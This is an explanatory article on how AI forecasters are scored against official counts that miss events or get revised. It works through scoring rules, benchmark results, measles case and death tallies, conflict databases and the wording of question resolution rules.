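# Scoring AI forecasters against undercounted official data

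## Forecasting questions, scoring rules and official counts

An AI forecaster is a computer system that assigns probabilities to future events, such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates in March or how many people with influenza a country's hospitals will admit next week. Researchers test these systems, and developers increasingly train them, by waiting for the answer and scoring the forecast against it. For many questions the answer is an official number, such as a health ministry's case count, a total from a death register or an unemployment rate. Official numbers are often too low because the agency that counts the events misses some of them. The numbers also often arrive late and change after publication. A forecaster that correctly predicts the true number can therefore score worse than one that correctly predicts the official number.

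### AI forecasters and the questions they answer

Most AI forecasters start from a general-purpose language model such as ChatGPT or Claude. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, writes that builders usually add a "scaffold", a program that leads the model through a long research process with prompts, tools and advice on when to create helper agents. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs regular tournaments between AI systems ("bots") and people, uses a simple scaffold for its own bots, consisting of a news summary and a short prompt. The model has to write down how much time remains, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, one scenario that ends in No and one that ends in Yes, before giving a probability. GreeneiBot2, which won the platform's spring 2026 tournament, had a more elaborate scaffold. Its maker says it ran several search services at once, took screenshots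 of the web pages that would settle the question, and combined the results of several runs.

Much of AI forecasters' advantage comes from the amount of research they can do. De Neufville (2026) writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a language model can do research in half an hour that would take the author a week. De Neufville works with the forecasting company Preseen, whose agent read Amharic election results in PDFs from Ethiopia's election board to answer a single tournament question.

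In other systems, the language model writes a program that produces the forecast, instead of reasoning to a probability itself. The program might be a statistical model of weekly hospital admissions fitted to past seasons. This approach suits tasks that call for a range of numbers every week for dozens of places.

A forecasting question names an event, a date and a rule for deciding the answer. Resolving the question means declaring the answer by that rule, using a stated source. One question in the Metaculus spring tournament was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver worldwide in the first quarter of 2026. People write questions like that by hand, but *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that generates many of its questions automatically. Its "market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Its "dataset" questions come from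 templates that a program fills in from public data series. An example is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10 per cent over the current month's figure. That question resolves on the contents of ACLED, a database of conflicts and protests, so a protest missing from the database does not count. In the 2024 paper, ACLED supplied 3,220 of the 6,435 questions in the bank, although each test round is meant to draw equally from every source.

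ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments both ask about events whose outcome nobody knows yet. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, call this the gold standard. The usual shortcut is to ask a model about past events while hiding later information, but some of that information tends to leak through. For example, when Paleka and colleagues searched the web for "wuhan" and restricted the results to before December 2018, before the pandemic made the Wuhan Institute of Virology famous, the institute still featured prominently.

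### Scoring a forecast

A common measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability of Yes, and o is 1 if the question resolves Yes and 0 if it resolves No. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 per cent scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the answer is Yes and 0.7² = 0.49 if it is No. A forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 on every question.

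The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher is better, and zero is perfect. The same 70 per cent forecast scores ln 0.7 = −0.36 on a Yes and ln 0.3 = −1.20 on a No. The logarithmic score penalises overconfidence far more than the Brier score does, because the Brier score can never exceed 1. In Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster who gives 99 per cent to an outcome that does not happen scores −4.6, and one who gives it 99.9 per cent scores −6.9.

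Both scores are proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A score equal to the probability placed on the correct answer lacks this property. In an example from Metaculus, forecasters are scored this way on whether a fair die will show a six. A forecaster who honestly reports 17 per cent averages 0.72, while one who believes 17 per cent but reports 5 per cent averages 0.80, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Under the logarithmic score, the honest forecast does better, averaging −0.45 against −0.54 for the exaggerated one.

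A line of algebra gives the same result for the Brier score. If a forecaster believes the chance of Yes is q and reports f, the expected score is q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f², which rearranges to (f − q)² + q(1 − q). The term q(1 − q) does not depend on f, and (f − q)² is zero only when f equals q.

FluSight, the influenza forecasting challenge run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for a time gave credit for probability placed on near misses. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) points out that this made the score improper.

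Epidemic forecasts usually concern a count, and forecasters often give them as a median with intervals around it. Bracher and colleagues set out the weighted interval score for this format, which the COVID-19 Forecast Hub adopted for the forecasts it collected from research teams. The score for a single interval is its width, plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. The penalty is the distance from the outcome to the nearer end of the interval, multiplied by 2/α, where α is the probability that the forecaster left outside the interval (0.2 for an 80 per cent interval). For the weighted interval score, each interval score is multiplied by α/2, the results are added to half the distance between the median and the outcome, and the total is divided by the number of intervals plus one half.

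Suppose a forecast of hospital admissions has a median of 100 and an 80 per cent interval from 80 to 130. If the hospitals admit 110 people, the interval score is just the width, 50, and the weighted interval score is (0.5 × 10 + 0.1 × 50) / 1.5 = 6.7. If they admit 150, the outcome lies 20 above the interval, so the interval score is 50 + 10 × 20 = 250 and the weighted score is (0.5 × 50 + 0.1 × 250) / 1.5 = 33.3. The Hub asked for eleven intervals, which adds terms to the calculation but doesn't make it harder. The weighted interval score is also proper, and it is measured in admissions, with lower scores again being better.

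Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70 per cent of the events they called 70 per cent likely happen, and likewise at every other level. Good calibration alone does not show skill. If half of a set of questions resolve Yes, a forecaster who says 50 per cent to every question is perfectly calibrated but shows no insight, and has a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who says 90 per cent to every question that resolves Yes and 10 per cent to the rest gets a better score of 0.01, but is poorly calibrated because the events they called 90 per cent likely happen every time. Paleka and colleagues therefore warn that judging forecasters by calibration can penalise useful forecasting.

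### Where AI forecasters stand

As of December 2026, the best AI forecasters are about level with the best people on the kinds of questions used in tournaments. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the latest round of the Metaculus series, a team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points per question behind a team of ten professional forecasters. The two-sided p-value was 0.935, meaning that two equally good teams would show a gap at least this large about 93 times in 100. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had trailed by 20.03 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer 2026 round.

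The points are differences in logarithmic score, multiplied by 100. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who gave the eventual outcome a 70.2 per cent chance and one who gave it 70 per cent would differ by 0.26 points.

ForecastBench compares AI systems with "superforecasters", the psychologist Philip Tetlock's name for people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The superforecasters were still ahead in October 2025, by a gap that Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger called modest in *How well can large language models predict the future?*. In July 2026 the benchmark's operator, the Forecasting Research Institute, announced probable parity in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters in accuracy (one-sided p = 0.41), as were systems from xAI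 and Google DeepMind. These systems are specialised, or at least specially equipped. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) puts ordinary chat models about six months behind them.

The superforecasters in the ForecastBench comparison answered their questions in 2024. The institute adjusts for the time gap statistically, but says the adjustment grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that these superforecasters worked largely alone with minimal updating, whereas they normally discuss and revise their forecasts. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' forecasts, but the complaint about the outdated baseline is fair. The Metaculus near-tie is better evidence because people and bots answered the same questions in the same season.

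In the institute's results, AI systems caught up with superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026, before any did so on market questions. By July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that uses only dataset questions. The institute suggests that language models may have an advantage on these questions because the work consists largely of looking up data and establishing base rates. Published data series settle these questions, so any fault in the series affects the scores where AI systems have progressed furthest.

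In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) gives the October standings on ForecastBench's accuracy index as 68.9 for superforecasters and 68.8 for the best AI systems. A perfect forecaster would score 100 on this index, and one who always says 50 per cent would score 50. Those values fit the formula 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the average Brier score, so the superforecasters' and AI systems' scores correspond to Brier scores of roughly 0.0967 and 0.0973. Over a thousand questions, the difference adds up to about 0.6, which is how far a fault in the data would have to shift the two totals relative to each other to close the gap.

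Suppose a question resolves No because the official count fell short of some threshold, when it should have resolved Yes. A forecaster who gave Yes a probability of f then scores f² instead of (1 − f)², a change of 2f − 1. The gap between two forecasters' scores therefore changes by twice the difference between their probabilities, or by 0.2 if they were ten percentage points apart. Three or four such questions in a thousand, all favouring the same forecaster, would be enough to swap the two forecasters' places.

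Incorrectly resolved questions don't affect the ranking where the forecasters agree, and errors that favour each forecaster about equally tend to cancel out. The ranking becomes biased when one forecaster has learned the source's usual errors and the other has not. Adding questions reduces chance differences but does not remove this bias, because the errors keep favouring the same forecaster.

### One outbreak, four numbers

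"The number of cases" can mean at least four things, and people who write, answer and score forecasting questions easily confuse them. A hypothetical outbreak helps to distinguish them.

In March, 1,000 people in a province catch measles. This is the true count, the number of events that happened, whether or not anyone recorded them. Nobody in the province ever learns it. Some of the sick stay at home and others see a doctor who mistakes the rash for something else, so the health ministry eventually records only 600 March cases. This is the recorded count, which isn't final until the autumn.

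In the meantime the ministry publishes the cases reported so far, so its count for March depends on the date one checks. On 7 April its website shows 450 cases, because several laboratories and most rural clinics have not yet sent in their reports. By 30 April the figure has risen to 540.

In February, a forecasting platform asked how many measles cases the ministry would report for March. Its rules said it would use the figure on the ministry's website on 30 April, so the question resolved to 540, even though the ministry later raised its total to 600. A 7 April date would have given 450, and no date would have given 1,000, because the ministry never reported that many cases. If the platform had asked whether the ministry would report more than 500 cases, the answer would have been No using the 7 April figure and Yes using the 30 April figure, for the same outbreak.

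Officials planning a vaccination campaign need the true total of 1,000 cases, because the people who stayed at home were infectious too. A forecaster who predicted in February that the province would have 1,000 cases would have been exactly right, but would have scored worse against the official count than one who predicted 540.

A score compares a forecast with the answer the question resolved to, but people who rely on the forecast often need the true count. When the two numbers differ, a good score may reflect skill at predicting events or at predicting how many of them the official data will show by a certain date, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

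## How events go missing from official counts or enter them late

In the hypothetical province, 1,000 people caught measles and the ministry eventually recorded 600 of them. Epidemiologists use a diagram called the surveillance pyramid to explain how the other 400 went unrecorded. The base represents every infection in the community, and the tip represents the cases a national agency publishes. At each level in between, the system captures only some of the cases from the level below.

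### From an infection to a published case

Suppose one of the 1,000 is a boy who catches measles and develops a fever and a rash. For his case to reach the ministry's published total, his parents first have to take him to a doctor rather than nurse him at home. The doctor then has to suspect measles and ask for a sample, and the parents have to agree. The laboratory has to find the virus, which it may miss if the doctor took the sample too early or too late. Finally, the clinic has to notify the ministry, and the ministry has to add the case to the total.

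The table gives each step an invented probability, which applies only to people who got through the step before.

| Step | Probability | People left of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Has noticeable symptoms | 0.95 | 950 |
| Seeks care | 0.80 | 760 |
| Takes a test | 0.90 | 684 |
| Gets a correct diagnosis | 0.95 | 650 |
| Clinic notifies the ministry | 0.94 | 611 |
| Ministry publishes the case | 0.98 | 599 |

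Multiplying the six probabilities gives an ascertainment rate, a, of 0.60. This is the probability that an event ever enters the official data. Although no single step loses more than one person in five, the six steps together lose two in five.

Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets*, use the same arithmetic to work back from a published count. In their example, 90 per cent of infections cause symptoms, 60 per cent of people with symptoms seek care, and the system reports 55 per cent of those who do. Multiplying these gives an ascertainment rate of about 0.30, so each reported case represents about 3.4 infections.

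Nobody knows the probabilities exactly, so *Estimating the Under-ascertainment of COVID-19 cases in Toronto, Ontario* gave each step a range of plausible values and combined the ranges by simulation. A single average can also mislead because severe illness is more likely to be recorded. A child who needs hospital treatment is far more likely to be tested than a sibling with a mild rash, so the disease looks more dangerous in recorded cases than it really is.

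Gibbons and colleagues use "under-ascertainment" only for infected people who never seek care, of whom there are 240 in the table. They use "underreporting" for people who seek care but whose cases never reach the public health authority, because a doctor missed the diagnosis or a clinic failed to report it. There are about 160 of these in the table. An auditor can find some of the 160 by comparing clinic and laboratory files with the ministry's list. Finding the other 240 requires a survey or blood tests in the community, because they left no files. The Toronto study uses "under-ascertainment" more broadly, for permanent loss at any step, and the word has that meaning from here on.

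### Four faults with different remedies

An official count can differ from the true count through random error, reporting delay, permanent loss or disagreement over what counts as a case.

Random error is variation due to chance. If each of the province's 1,000 infections independently had a 0.6 chance of entering the record, the recorded count would have a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.6 × 0.4) = 15.5 and would usually fall between 570 and 630. Typing mistakes and duplicate entries add to the variation. Averaging over many weeks or provinces reduces random error, and a forecaster can allow for it with a slightly wider interval.

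The ministry's website showed 450 cases on 7 April and 540 on 30 April because of reporting delay. Waiting solves this problem, and people who can't wait can estimate how many reports are still to come. How long to wait depends on the agency. In *Toward World Models for Epidemiology*, Memon, Su and colleagues (2026) tracked counts of influenza-like illness in several Latin American countries and found that some countries' counts reached their final values much sooner than others. National US measles figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) lag behind those of the states, according to CNN.

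Waiting does not reduce permanent loss, and averaging doesn't help either, because the error always has the same sign. To estimate the loss, a researcher needs evidence from outside the record, such as a household survey. Of the 550 infections missing from the ministry's website on 7 April, 150 were late and 400 would never be recorded, but the published figure doesn't show this split. A statistician who corrected perfectly for delay would still get a total of 600, which leaves out the 400 that were never recorded.

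People can know about every event and still disagree about which ones count as cases. A surveillance case definition sets uniform criteria so that officials in different places count consistently, and the CDC warns doctors not to use it to diagnose patients. The criteria affect rates as well as totals. Faust (2026), in *State and territorial epidemiologists agree on new measles definition*, imagines 100 people who test positive, five of whom go to hospital, for a hospitalisation rate of 5 per cent. If the definition also required certain symptoms, only 50 of them might count as cases, and the same five people in hospital would make the rate 10 per cent. Better data collection cannot resolve this kind of disagreement, so officials have to agree on a definition or at least state which one each figure uses.

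An undercount can fit more than one fault. Shastri (2026), in *There are already more U.S. measles cases this year*, reports that Texas had 182 probable measles cases among minors in Gaines County in March 2025 that officials could not confirm for lack of information. Including them would have raised the county's confirmed total for the whole outbreak, 414, by 44 per cent. Their absence could be attributed to either missing information or a strict definition.

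### When the ascertainment rate changes

If N is the true count and R the recorded count, then on average R = aN. From one week to the next, the record grows by a factor of

R₂/R₁ = (a₂/a₁) × (N₂/N₁).

When a is constant, the first fraction equals one, and the recorded count, though too low, rises and falls in proportion to the outbreak. When a changes, the recorded trend is partly or wholly false. Suppose infections fall from 1,000 to 900 in a week while new testing sites raise a from 0.30 to 0.36. Recorded cases then rise by 8 per cent, from 300 to 324, while the outbreak shrinks by 10 per cent.

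Whether the shortfall is steady matters a great deal for questions about change, such as ForecastBench's question on whether protests in Niger will rise by at least 10 per cent. A database that always captured half the protests would give the right answer, apart from chance, but it might not if more local monitors were hired in the middle of the month. Forecasters can also easily allow for a steady shortfall, since past recorded counts already reflect it, but those counts give little warning that a health department will close a laboratory next month.

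*Reporting errors in infectious disease outbreaks* reaches a similar conclusion about estimates of how an epidemic spreads. Underreporting has little effect on the estimates if the fraction of cases reported stays roughly steady, but they can be substantially wrong if it varies. In data from the 2009 H1N1 influenza outbreak in La Gloria, Mexico, ignoring underreporting produced errors of up to 34 per cent.

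Testing policy is one cause of such changes. Ontario altered its criteria for COVID-19 tests several times in the spring of 2020, then opened testing to anyone with symptoms on 24 May. The Toronto researchers therefore ended their study the day before and estimated the loss separately for three periods with different criteria. News of a rising count can also make the count rise faster. Gibbons and colleagues expect health systems to capture a larger share of cases in outbreak years, when media coverage leads more people to see a doctor and doctors order more tests.

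The reporting rate also depends on who is ill and where. Gibbons and colleagues cite evidence that children under 15 are more likely than adults aged 30 to 64 to see a doctor about gastroenteritis, so an outbreak that moved from schools to workplaces would appear to shrink. *Infectious Disease Underreporting Is Predicted by Country-Level Preparedness, Politics, and Pathogen Severity* collected estimated reporting rates for 32 pathogens across 52 countries. Reporting was more complete for deadlier pathogens and in countries better prepared for epidemics. A well-prepared country can therefore report more cases than a badly prepared one with the same number of infections.

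### Missing measles cases in 2025

In April 2025, during a measles outbreak centred on West Texas, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., repeatedly said that cases had plateaued. Texas had just reported 234 new cases in three weeks, 39 per cent more than in the previous three weeks. Christensen's *US measles cases are undercounted, experts say* quotes Amesh Adalja of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who objected that nobody could call the outbreak flat without knowing what share of cases the system was capturing. The same objection applies to the 39 per cent rise, because more testing could have produced part of it.

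CNN had counted at least 760 US cases by then, and many experts thought the true number was in the thousands. According to NY1 (2025), David Sugerman, who led the CDC's measles response, told the agency's vaccine advisers that families often mentioned earlier cases who had recovered without being tested. Christensen adds that many people in the Mennonite community at the centre of the outbreak preferred home remedies to doctors. Federal funding cuts also forced Dallas County to lay off 21 health workers, including three in laboratories that detect measles. Such cuts can lower the ascertainment rate while an outbreak is growing.

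Some experts also inferred an undercount from the number of deaths. Measles typically kills up to three in every 1,000 people with a recorded case, and this outbreak had three deaths in 668 cases. This is weak evidence, because a fatality rate of three per 1,000 implies two deaths in 668 cases, and chance alone would produce three or more about a third of the time. At one per 1,000, that probability falls to about 3 per cent, so the strength of the inference depends on a rate that nobody knows precisely.

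Later studies provide firmer evidence of undercounting. Shastri reports early findings that the Texas measles outbreak may have been nearly twice the size of its 762 known cases, which would put *a* slightly above 0.5. A larger share of cases seems to have gone uncounted on the Utah-Arizona border. Goodman, in *Newer testing methods suggest significant silent spread of measles in the US*, reports that parents there told doctors in June that their children had just recovered from full-body rashes. Because patients declined tests, the outbreak had no official case until 8 August.

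Utah's state epidemiologist, Leisha Nolen, told Shastri that the total for that outbreak might be three to four times the known size. George Washington University's *New Evidence Suggests Measles is Spreading Silently in the U.S* (2026) puts it at 6.5 times or more, based on genetic sequencing of the virus. Nolen's estimate implies an ascertainment rate of 0.25 to 0.33, and the university's implies a rate of at most 0.15. The university also cites wastewater monitoring in Oregon, which detected measles virus 100 times across 23 counties when the state had six reported cases. One infected person can cause several detections, but six people are unlikely to account for detections in 23 counties.

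South Carolina's health department considers its total of 997 measles cases an undercount, and its acting director told Shastri that the size of the undercount was unknowable and might vary during the outbreak. A national measles count combines states that detect very different shares of their cases, so no single multiplier can correct it, and its trend depends partly on which state is having the outbreak.

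### Measles deaths in 2026

Officials are less likely to overlook a measles death than a nonfatal case, but official death counts can still differ. In early December 2026, the CDC listed 12 measles deaths in the United States for the year, while state and local health departments had reported 17: nine in Pennsylvania, four in Wisconsin, two in New York, and one each in Virginia and Indiana.

On 25 August, Pennsylvania announced two measles-associated deaths in Lancaster County, its first in 35 years. CIDRAP's *‘Died with, not from’ was a real COVID problem*, an opinion piece by a Stanford physician who largely sides with the state, describes the dispute that followed. The CDC first offered its condolences. The next day Kennedy suggested on social media that the governor's staff might have fabricated the deaths, and the county coroner also disputed one of them. On 30 August, the CDC's weekly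 update had an asterisk in place of the two deaths. The agency said it didn't have enough information to tell whether measles had contributed to the deaths or the two people had died of something else while infected.

Both were infants. One was a newborn whose mother had become severely ill with measles and gone into labour about a month early. He died with a torn spleen, and his lung tissue contained measles virus. The coroner listed measles on the death certificate as a contributing condition, but said he did not personally believe that it had contributed. *Coroner Confirms Measles Killed Pennsylvania Infant As Federal Count Still Lags* (Vohnoutka, 2026) reports that by 10 September a coroner had confirmed that measles killed the other infant, who was six weeks old, and that the CDC had still added neither death to its count.

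The CDC's director, Erica Schwartz, decided to rely on death certificates instead of reports from state health departments. ABC News' *State health officials should make the call on measles deaths* (2026) reports that some experts suspected Kennedy, a longtime critic of vaccines, was behind the lower tally, but that Schwartz said the decision was hers. In ABC News' *CDC director draws doubts from employees and ire from legislators* (2026), she describes the change as part of an effort to restore trust in the agency.

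A reasonable argument for using certificates is that the states did not all apply the same rule. EconoTimes' *States Report 17 Measles-Associated Deaths as CDC Lists 12* (2026) describes two of the rules. Pennsylvania counted deaths within 30 days of the first symptoms if the person had clinical signs and a positive test, unless another cause explained the death. Wisconsin also required a death certificate that named measles as a cause or significant contributor. The total of 17 therefore combines deaths that met different standards. The COVID-19 pandemic had also left many people wary of counts that included patients who died with the virus but not from it.

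The CIDRAP piece argues that the comparison with COVID-19 fails because hospitals do not screen for measles. During the pandemic, many hospitals tested every patient they admitted, so they found many infections unrelated to the patient's illness. Doctors usually test for measles because they have a reason to suspect it. Measles also tends to kill through complications such as pneumonia, so counting only deaths with measles as the immediate cause would exclude many deaths that measles led to.

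The states could also point to precedent, since the CDC had historically relied on their determinations (Godoy, 2026, *How to define a measles death*). In 2025 it counted a death in New Mexico while the investigation was still open. Whichever rule is better, the switch makes the CDC's death counts for 2025 and 2026 not directly comparable, as a change in the ascertainment rate would.

On 7 December the Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists, which sets the definitions health departments use to count diseases, unanimously adopted a definition of measles-associated deaths. According to ABC News' *What should count as a measles-associated death?* (2026), the person must have tested positive for measles or had symptoms after contact with someone who had it. They must also have died within 30 days of the illness without recovering in between, or died of a documented measles complication.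 Deaths from external causes such as car crashes do not count.

The definition leaves some cases unclear. Faust reads the 30-day limit as applying only to people who seemed to recover, so a child who died on a ventilator on day 40 would count. Measles can destroy much of a person's existing immunity to other infections, so a child who recovered from measles and died of pneumonia two months later might have died because of the virus. Faust doubts that many such deaths would meet the definition.

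The council also said that state officials, not the CDC, should have the final word on each death. Even with a shared definition, two officials could disagree about whether measles led to the death of the newborn in Lancaster County. The council asked the CDC to accept the states' counts and publish them before the end of the year. The CDC said it would review the recommendation.

The CDC has not broken down the gap of five deaths, but some of it may be due to delay. Its figure ran to 3 December, and New York's second death became public on 4 December. Deaths may also be missing from both totals. Two of the 17 deaths were newborns who had caught measles in the womb, and no rule specifically requires anyone to report such deaths, so earlier ones may have gone unnoticed. The fatality rate doesn't show which total is closer to the truth, because with 6,943 confirmed cases, 12 deaths give 1.7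 per 1,000 and 17 give 2.4, both within the usual range of one to three. A question about measles deaths in 2026 could have resolved to either number, depending on the source it named.

### Conflict deaths and recorded crime

Wars often destroy the hospitals and offices that count the dead. In *Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip*, Jamaluddine and colleagues (2025) estimated that 64,260 people died of injuries there between 7 October 2023 and 30 June 2024. Gaza's health ministry had recorded 37,877 deaths, about 59 per cent of the estimate. Even the lower end of the estimate's 95 per cent interval (55,298 to 78,525), which is based on the overlap between separate lists of the dead, is far above the ministry's figure.

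Crimes can go missing from official counts even after the victim has told the police. *Crime-recording: making the victim count* (Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, 2014) found that police in England and Wales were failing to record 19 per cent of the crimes reported to them, or more than 800,000 a year. For violence against the person, the share was 33 per cent. If the police had recorded every violent offence reported to them, recorded violence would have risen by about half even if the number of attacks had stayed the same.

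## How a forecasting question decides which number is right

Whoever writes a question about US measles deaths in 2026 has to choose between the CDC's count and the states' before anyone makes a forecast. The writer does this by naming a source in the resolution rules. The rules also set a date for reading the source, specify whether later revisions count and sometimes cover what happens if the source disappears. Each of these choices changes what forecasters have to predict.

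### Measles questions and their rules

The simplest rule is to use the number shown on one page at a set time. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How many measles cases in the U.S. will be reported* (2025) opened in May 2025 and covered the first nine months of that year. The answer was the total shown in a shaded box on the CDC's measles page at 5 pm Eastern time on 1 October. That total fell between 1,500 and 1,649, a range the crowd's final forecast had given a 96 per cent chance. A late-September case that reached the CDC in mid-October did not count. Forecasters therefore had to predict how quickly health departments would report cases, as well as how many people would catch measles.

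Good Judgment Open's *Between the week starting 9 November 2025 and week starting 29 March* (2025) was about whether the CDC would report 40 or more cases in any single week that winter. The CDC's weekly table sorts cases by the date the rash began, so a case reported late raises the figure for a past week. The rules accepted only revisions made within a week of the first report. Suppose the CDC first lists 34 cases for a week, raises the figure to 38 seven days later and reaches 45 after a month. The table then shows more than 40 cases, but under the rules the week counts as 38. Without a cut-off, nobody could declare the answer No until the CDC had stopped revising. The question closed Yes in early December.

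On a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a rough probability. Nearly 5,000 people have traded on a question about the 2026 US measles total on Polymarket, a prediction market. According to Polymarket Explorer's *Measles cases in US in 2026*, only cases on the CDC's counter qualify, regardless of what state agencies report.

Accrue's *Measles cases in U.S. by April 30?* had the same rule and offered contracts at several thresholds. The contract for at least 1,775 cases finished at 100 per cent and the one for at least 1,800 at 1.8 per cent, which implies that the CDC's count was between 1,775 and 1,799. At most 25 more confirmed cases would have been enough to change who got paid. Gaines County had 182 unconfirmed cases in 2025, more than seven times that number.

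The exchange Kalshi also uses the CDC's count but can check it later. Under the contract terms in Kalshi's *MEASLES*, the exchange waits for the CDC's full-year data if the count has not passed the threshold by the end of the year. Polymarket's question stops at midnight on 31 December. A case from late December that the CDC adds in January can therefore count toward Kalshi's threshold but not Polymarket's, so a trader could reasonably give the same threshold a higher probability on Kalshi.

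Kalshi also settles a contract as Yes on the first morning after the count passes the threshold and ignores later revisions. If the CDC removed some duplicates and the total fell back below the threshold, the contract would remain settled as Yes.

| Question | Source | Time of reading | Later revisions | If the source fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Forecasting Initiative: total for January to September 2025 | One box on a CDC page | 5 pm, 1 October 2025 | Do not count | No rule given |
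| Good Judgment Open: 40 cases in a week | CDC weekly table | Each week until late March 2026 | Count for one week | No rule given |
| Polymarket Explorer: total for 2026 | CDC counter only | Up to midnight, 31 December 2026 | Do not count | Another credible source |
| Kalshi: total for a year | CDC website | 10 am after the count passes the threshold or full-year data appear | Do not count | Exchange decides |

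### First figures and later ones

A data vintage is a dataset as it stood on a given publication date. *Predictive Uncertainty with Revised Economic Data* (2026) relates two vintages as B = A + D, where A is the first official estimate, B is a later one and D is the sum of the revisions in between. The hypothetical province's count was 450 cases in the April 7 vintage and 540 in the April 30 vintage, so D was 90. To predict the April 7 figure, a forecaster has to estimate the size of the outbreak and how much the clinics will report in the first week. To predict the April 30 figure, the forecaster also has to estimate D.

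Ahmed (2026), in *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions*, proposes forecasting both the first published number and a later one, and treats neither as the final truth. The later number is the current official value a fixed number of days after first publication (180 by default), so every month's figure has the same time to be revised.

Some question writers also wait before checking the data, to give late reports some time to arrive. Good Judgment Open, for example, has a question on how many deaths the conflict database ACLED will record in the Asia-Pacific region in 2026. It stops taking forecasts on 31 December but will not check the data before 12 January 2027.

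### When the source disappears

Polymarket's rule allows the use of "another credible source" if the CDC's counter becomes unavailable, but doesn't name one. The obvious replacement would be a tally of state reports, which the rule excludes while the counter is running. Because the CDC's figures tend to lag behind the states', switching to that tally could raise the final number even if no one else fell ill.

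Kalshi keeps more discretion. When missing data leave the outcome undetermined, Kalshi decides how to divide the money fairly between the two sides. In a filing with the US futures regulator, it also describes switching to a new source agency, which would have to be "objective and verifiable".

Forecasting platforms can instead annul a question, which means cancelling it without scoring anyone. This is fair to the forecasters, but it removes questions about agencies that stop publishing and keeps questions about agencies that still publish but miss more cases than before.

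### Questions made in bulk

AI benchmarks need more questions than people can easily write by hand, and public datasets are an easy source of them. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes two question templates that ForecastBench applied to ACLED data in late 2025. In the first, forecasters predict whether a country will have more events of some type, such as protests in Sri Lanka, in the 30 days before a given date than in an average 30 days of the preceding 360. In the second, they predict whether it will have more than ten times that average. All 20 of the tenfold questions resolved No. A moderate undercount would rarely change such an answer, but it could easily change the answer to a question about any increase at all, where a few missing protests may be enough.

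ACLED is one of five datasets that Karger and colleagues list as sources. Yahoo! Finance supplies share prices, Wikipedia supplies facts such as chess players' ratings, and DBnomics supplies series such as temperatures at French weather stations. The fifth is FRED, an economic database that includes both official estimates, such as inflation, and series that agencies never revise. None of the five is a health agency, so questions about disease counts come mainly from forecasting platforms and prediction markets.

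ACLED and FRED supplied most of the dataset questions in the 2024 bank, but they have much less influence on the overall score because each round is meant to draw equally from every source. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) notes that dataset and market questions get equal weight, so ACLED and FRED, as two of the five datasets, account for about a fifth of the score. The share that depends on counts and official estimates may be higher, because some market questions also concern things like casualties in ongoing wars, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out.

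ForecastBench resolves its dataset questions on revised values. Karger and colleagues write that the benchmark continuously updates the answers to match the latest available data, so a forecast's score can change long after the date it was about. Forecasters submit their predictions before that date, which avoids the problem that *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (2026) found in a test where one system had data published too late for its competitor to use.

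Togo is an example of how much an early answer can differ from a later one. ACLED's *Data update* (2026) announced a new source that accounts for about 67 per cent of the unique events recorded in Togo and whose data arrive roughly three weeks late. Suppose someone counts the events of the past 30 days on the day the period ends. The count is complete for the first nine days but includes only a third of the events from the other 21, so it captures about 53 per cent of the events ACLED will eventually show. Even if unrest had risen by half, the count would show a fall of about 20 per cent from a complete baseline. ForecastBench's method would correct the answer within weeks, but the answer would stay wrong if the rule were to check the database only once.

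Continuous updating doesn't help when coverage differs before and after some date. ACLED warns that three new sources raised its event counts for Haiti by about 5 per cent from January 2025, with no matching data for earlier years. In a question that compares 2025 with 2024, that rise would look like an increase in actual events.

### Automated questions and resolver errors

Language models can now write questions from news stories and look up the answers. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used them to draft 14,073 questions and filter these down to 1,499, with deadlines between October and December 2025. In January 2026, three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro resolved the questions, and an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 handled the 131 on which they disagreed.

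An expert forecaster then resolved 100 randomly chosen questions by hand and found that the system had made four errors. It had given two wrong yes-or-no answers and had failed to annul two questions that lacked usable data. Bosse and colleagues estimate the system's error rate at 4.9 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.6 to 9.8. Their estimate is above 4 per cent because their method in effect adds two imaginary results to the sample, one wrong and one correct, giving 5/102. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1 to 5 per cent for an earlier automated system.

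Two wrong answers in 100 would be 20 in a thousand. Just three or four in a thousand could change the order of the leading forecasters on ForecastBench if those errors all favoured the same one. Resolver errors probably don't all favour one forecaster, but they may not be purely random either. The Gemini agents tended to rely on search snippets without checking whether the rules allowed the source. They also gave the wrong answer to a question about additions to the US sanctions list because they treated a lack of search results as evidence that nothing had happened.

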